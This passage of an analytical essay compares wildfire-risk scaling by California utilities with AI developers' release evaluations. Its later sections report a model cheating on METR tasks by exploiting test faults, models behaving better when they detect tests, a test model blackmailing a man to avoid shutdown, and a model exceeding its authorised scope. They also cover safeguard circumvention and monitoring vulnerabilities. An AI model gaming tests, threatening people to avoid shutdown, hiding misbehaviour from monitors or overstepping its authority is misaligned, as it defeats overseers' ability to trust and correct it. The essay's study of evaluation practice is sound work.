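SDG&E uses a different function, based on studies of how people react to accidents that kill many people at once. It converts losses into "equivalent fatalities" and applies a power function with an exponent of −1.47. If this means that $x$ equivalent deaths count as $x^{1.47}$, then 100 count as about 870 and 1,000 count as about 25,700, a multiplier of nearly 26. This would fit the estimate by the Public Advocates Office (2026), the CPUC's independent consumer advocate, that SDG&E's multiplier could easily exceed 20 and has no upper limit. SDG&E's largest scaled loss was $211 billion. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance objects that SDG&E applies a scale designed for deaths to financial losses, and it found no other industry that does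 this.

### The arguments for and against scaling

The Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2026) quotes the utilities' reasons for scaling in its September reply. The utilities say that people are highly averse to events such as the Camp Fire, and that treating all losses equally conflicts with common sense. They compare 7,000 people who each cut a finger while making dinner with neighbours who are seriously injured in an explosion. The expected losses may be similar, they say, but the public would worry far more about the explosion. They also warn that without scaling they would postpone worthwhile projects and leave more wildfire risk in place.

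The alliance replies that if a utility's equipment sent 7,000 people to hospital for stitches, that would be a scandal too. It also cites a review by Rheinberger and Treich, which found it unclear whether people are, or should be, especially averse to catastrophes. But many people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, so some extra weight for large losses seems reasonable. The alliance accepts the point about insurance but adds that people can afford only so much of it. Counting every dollar equally is also a value judgement, and the utilities are right that it needs a defence.

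The case for these particular functions is much weaker. PG&E's factor measures what a few investors wanted to be paid in 2018. By late 2025 only nine wildfire catastrophe bonds had been issued in California, and PG&E may no longer buy that kind of cover because its customers now fund its wildfire insurance directly. CPUC staff had accepted the factor because customers would pay such premiums, but that argument fails if PG&E can't buy the cover. The Public Advocates Office adds that it's unreasonable to assume that people in SDG&E's territory are much more averse to large wildfires than people in PG&E's.

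Scaling can also count the same danger twice, because PG&E and SDG&E already model extreme losses with a *power law*, a distribution in which very large losses are rare but not negligible. PG&E cuts its distribution off at $100 billion, five times the loss from the Camp Fire, and has argued that scaling is needed because this cutoff may understate the risk. But scaling should reflect how much people would pay to avoid large fires, not correct the forecast of how large they get. If PG&E thinks the cutoff is too low, it should raise it or test several, as the alliance suggests.

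The Public Advocates Office wants the utilities to choose projects without scaling until the CPUC develops a common method. It would base that method on expected utility theory, in which the weight given to a large loss depends on how much more each additional dollar of loss hurts the people who bear it. According to the Mussey Grade Road Alliance, TURN and the Energy Producers and Users Coalition take a similar position. The alliance also prefers this approach, but offers a compromise in case the CPUC isn't ready to rule on scaling. A utility could submit a list of projects chosen with scaling if it also submitted one chosen without it, and the CPUC could approve either.

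The alliance argues that wrongly approving a project is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because a utility can add a rejected project later but can't recover the money spent on burying a line. But if the CPUC rejects a project and the line starts a fire that destroys a town before the decision is reconsidered, that loss can't be undone either. The argument works best for lines that PG&E can protect cheaply in the meantime.

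Scaling may have little effect on how many miles of line PG&E buries. PG&E told the Public Advocates Office that burial has an unscaled ratio above 1 on 10,634 miles of its overhead lines. In 2021 it had announced a plan to bury 10,000 miles, so it could meet that target without scaling, although scaling might change which lines it chose. However, the 10,634 figure comes from PG&E's own estimates of absolute risk, which the advisory board wants Energy Safety to treat with caution.

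A ratio also depends on where the savings go. Suppose burial costs $30 million, saves $20 million in maintenance and prevents $15 million in wildfire losses. The utilities would subtract the savings from the cost, which gives

$$\frac{15}{30-20}=1.5.$$

CPUC staff would add them to the benefits, which gives

$$\frac{15+20}{30}\approx 1.17.$$

Both methods give the same answer on whether this project is worthwhile, but they can rank projects differently. If the savings exceed the cost, the utilities' ratio becomes negative even though the project is excellent. The Public Advocates Office notes that burial usually saves more maintenance than the alternatives, so the utilities' method tends to favour burial.

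The CPUC had not settled these questions when the alliance filed its reply on 8 September 2026. PG&E was due to submit its burial plan in the third quarter of that year, and the CPUC's president aims to finish evaluating the first plans in 2028.

### Which steps of good practice were taken

| Step | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Fix the permitted use | Partly. The CPUC requires expected values for cost-benefit calculations, but utilities use the same risk figures to rank lines and to justify spending, without separate standards of evidence. |
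| Commit to a method before seeing the results | Poor. PG&E changed its 2023 plan after the hearings, and the utilities now want to choose between two ratios that they will have already calculated. |
| List and grade the assumptions | Partly. Outsiders know which periods the weather comes from and how PG&E got its factor of 7.5. The board found in 2025 that utilities didn't fully describe the uncertainty in their ignition models. |
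| Test under extreme conditions | Poor. Technosylva's evidence for high winds started at 18.6 mph. |
| Measure how far the answer depends on each assumption | Partly. The CPUC requires ratios with and without scaling. The board had to recommend comparing rankings by average and worst outcomes. |
| Allow independent challenge | Good. Consumer groups and the state's own advocate proposed alternatives, although PG&E's late changes limited their analysis in 2023. |
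| Explain the decision | Good. The CPUC gave reasons in 2023 that didn't depend on the disputed fire simulations, but it left the 99% claim untested. |

Edison could use the January 2025 fires to improve on the weakest of these steps. Its weather data end in 2021, so its model has never used the days on which those fires burned. Edison could start simulated fires where the Palisades and Eaton fires began, once with the recorded weather of 7 January and once with each of its selected days for that area, and compare the burnt areas and destroyed buildings with what happened. The cause of each fire doesn't matter, because the test concerns only how it spread. If the simulations greatly underestimate the damage even with the recorded weather, the equations are at fault, and adding more extreme days won't fix them.

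## Release decisions at AI developers

AI developers mostly judge the safety of their own models, and they earn money if they conclude that a model is safe to release. California's utilities, by contrast, have to defend their risk figures to a regulator. Some of those figures are eventually tested against actual fires, whereas AI developers are often assessing harms that have never happened.

The large developers have policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that name dangerous capabilities and set a threshold for each. Before a release, staff and outside testers give the model simulated tasks in areas such as hacking, biology and AI research. Other AI models grade many of the results because there are too many for people to read. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents gives an idea of the scale. Software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts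 a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* After the release tests, staff weigh the scores against their own experience of the model, and the company records whether the model crosses each threshold.

Anthropic published the *system card* (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In it, the company concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold for automating AI research, because the model was "not close to substituting for" Anthropic's researchers and hadn't sped up their work dramatically enough.

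Staff judgement is a weak basis for such a conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which drew on a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. A later experiment suggested that newer tools sped programmers up, but METR (2026) warns that their own estimates of the gain can be "quite unreliable".

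### How to count cheating

METR measures a model's *time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is a length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can run for two hours. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, of roughly the form

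$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the probability is one half.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of solving the task. Suppose it attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours, solves three, cheats on four and fails three. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, and its time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If METR excludes the four attempts with cheating, three of the remaining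 six are successes and the horizon is about 16 hours.

The real results differed far more.

| How METR counts a cheat | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have solved the task honestly. |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The tasks it cheated on were no harder for it than the others. |
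| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given | Cheating shows the same ability as solving the task. |

The middle rule left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so it is less neutral than it may look. The last rule is hard to defend for research tasks, since a fake result is useless to a laboratory. It makes a little more sense for hacking tasks, which test the skill of finding faults in someone's software.

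METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of competing models. This is reasonable for a model close to the trend, but the trend would be poor evidence about a model that leapt far ahead of it, which is the kind of model the threshold is most needed to catch.

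### Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

When deciding whether to release a model, developers consider capability thresholds and also test in simulated settings whether the model will lie, exceed its instructions or do damage. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the results may not carry over to a different setting. The same may be true of language-model simulations of people.

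Tests can understate how often a model causes harm, partly because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but detects 90% of tests and does nothing harmful in those. Testers will then see harm in 0.1% of tests, a tenth of the true rate.

Anthropic measures how often its models mention being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in fewer than 1% of the transcripts in its baseline behavioural audit, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. It did so more often in a test of destructive actions that used a simulated computer system. Both rates count only what the model wrote. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic that a previous model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished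 tests from real use, though with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

Anthropic also ran a more direct check on Opus 4.7, similar to an ablation, in which researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to recognising a test. Deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. The suppression may have disturbed something else, so the experiment doesn't show how the model behaves with real customers. But the result makes ordinary tests less reassuring, and according to longform.social, Anthropic hadn't fully resolved the question when it released the model.

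Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, criticised studies that test models for *scheming*, which means secretly working against the people in charge of them. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes AISI's complaints that many such studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and exaggerate their findings. In one test at Anthropic, a model threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair if he shut it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options. The test shows that the model can resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

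The version AISI tests also may not be the one the public gets. Its experts found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI couldn't verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Good behaviour may become harder to interpret as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour partly reassured METR because it was fairly open and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A critic could fairly ask what result would count as good news. METR answers that no test before release can distinguish a safer model from one that hides its misbehaviour better, and that evaluators would need deep access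 to the developer's internal systems to tell them apart.

### AI models as judges of AI progress

Developers worry about *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which each AI model helps build a more capable one sooner, because it could leave less time for safety checks. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index to track how much of its research Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with over 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

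Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, drawing on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The distinction between "close direction" and "supervision" is a fine one, so an AI rater could easily confuse AL3 with AL4. Suppose that 80% of the work was really at AL3 and 10% at AL4, and the rater wrongly promoted a fifth of the AL3 work. The index would show

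$$10\%+0.2\times 80\%=26\%.$$

The low figure for February doesn't rule this out. If little work had reached AL3 by then, the same rater would have had little to promote. Anthropic could check by having people, ideally from outside the company, rate a few hundred of the same records without seeing the AI's ratings.

Even if 26% is right, it doesn't mean that research is much faster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found no sustained doubling of the pace of research. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The two findings are compatible because the index measures who does the work, while the card was concerned with how fast the whole process moves. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of only

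$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx 1.35.$$

AI also helps with the other work, so the true figure could be higher. Suppose AI-led work goes five times as fast, the 64% at AL3 goes 1.4 times as fast, and the remaining 10% stays at the same speed. All the work together then takes $0.26/5+0.64/1.4+0.10\approx 0.61$ of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.6. Under Amdahl's law, the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the slow part at Anthropic.

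Other measures of AI's contribution have the same weakness. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates that this more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code was as good as before. Not all of his colleagues at METR agree with him. But even if each researcher's output doubles, a laboratory may not progress twice as fast, because its researchers may have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

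The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold depends on the pace of progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it hadn't reached that point.

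METR spent 11 weeks examining this claim and published its findings on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true speed-up. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. The system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually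 slow, which would make the speed-up look larger.

Whether this crosses the threshold depends partly on what the threshold counts. METR's uncertain estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone multiplied the pace by

$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)=1.72,$$

and the ends of the 95% interval become 1.4 and 2.4. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, reads the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the threshold has already been crossed. Someone who counts only AI's contribution could put Anthropic a little short of it. The evidence doesn't exclude either reading, so the company also needs a rule for what to do when it can't tell.

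### Acting on an unclear result

A developer could add safeguards only once the evidence shows that a model is over a threshold, or it could keep them in place until the evidence shows that the model is under it. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 20 hours. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is 5 to 40 hours, so the model could be on either side, and the developer would release it normally under the first rule but add safeguards under the second. The first rule rewards poor tests, because a wide interval makes it harder to show that a model is over the threshold, while the second gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests.

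OpenAI followed something like the second rule in August 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused any of its internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. Anthropic similarly says in its card for Opus 5 that it will "treat the model as having" the capability to help make weapons that already exist.

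The second rule also has drawbacks. Every test leaves some doubt, so a company that took "cannot rule out" literally would restrict every model, including those that help defenders find security flaws. The levee agency would ask how likely the capability is and how much harm it could do compared with the cost of the safeguard, but "cannot rule out" gives neither figure. It would be more useful if OpenAI said what result would have let it rule the capability out.

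OpenAI dropped a public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Restricting access is a sensible response to dangerous hacking skills, but it does less to solve this problem, because a model could exceed its instructions with any customer. Holding the model back therefore seems the better choice. The failed tests may have exaggerated the problem, but they at least gave OpenAI something specific to investigate.

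Developers also take precautions that their policies don't require. In unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, hugobowne writes that Anthropic limited access because of the model's cyber capabilities, not because of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. This was cautious, but a company can also remove restrictions that it added at its own discretion. Outsiders can judge whether it uses this discretion selectively only if it publishes its decisions to go ahead as well as its decisions to hold back.

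### Evaluators inside the companies

The developer writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, employs the people who interpret the results and profits from a release. Outside evaluators can reduce this conflict of interest if they see the evidence and can publish what they find, but they depend on the developer for access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though its *Featured Research* says that developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties.

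Control over publication has been just as contentious. In METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the arrangement as robust oversight. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

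OpenAI also dismissed three employees that autumn. Two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company, with access close to that of its own risk staff. They can't see customer data or legal advice, and they don't normally see the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings and can redact only narrow categories of information agreed beforehand. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly.

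METR's November report came from a separate project, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and he promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. His reason is plausible, but readers can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the business. A second evaluator could read the full evidence and publish only whether it agrees with METR.

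OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The evaluators will first examine alignment and safeguards in models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they won't have the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

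Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess four claims:

1. Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact anything because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo can't independently confirm something employees tell it, Apollo may publish the information only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

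The fourth claim probably matters most, because the second and third depend on it. If OpenAI's monitoring can't detect a model working against its developers, then finding no such behavior in tests and internal use is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. There is already some reason to doubt the monitoring. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research finished testing it for three weeks, and METR's *Updates* reports that they found a number of new vulnerabilities.
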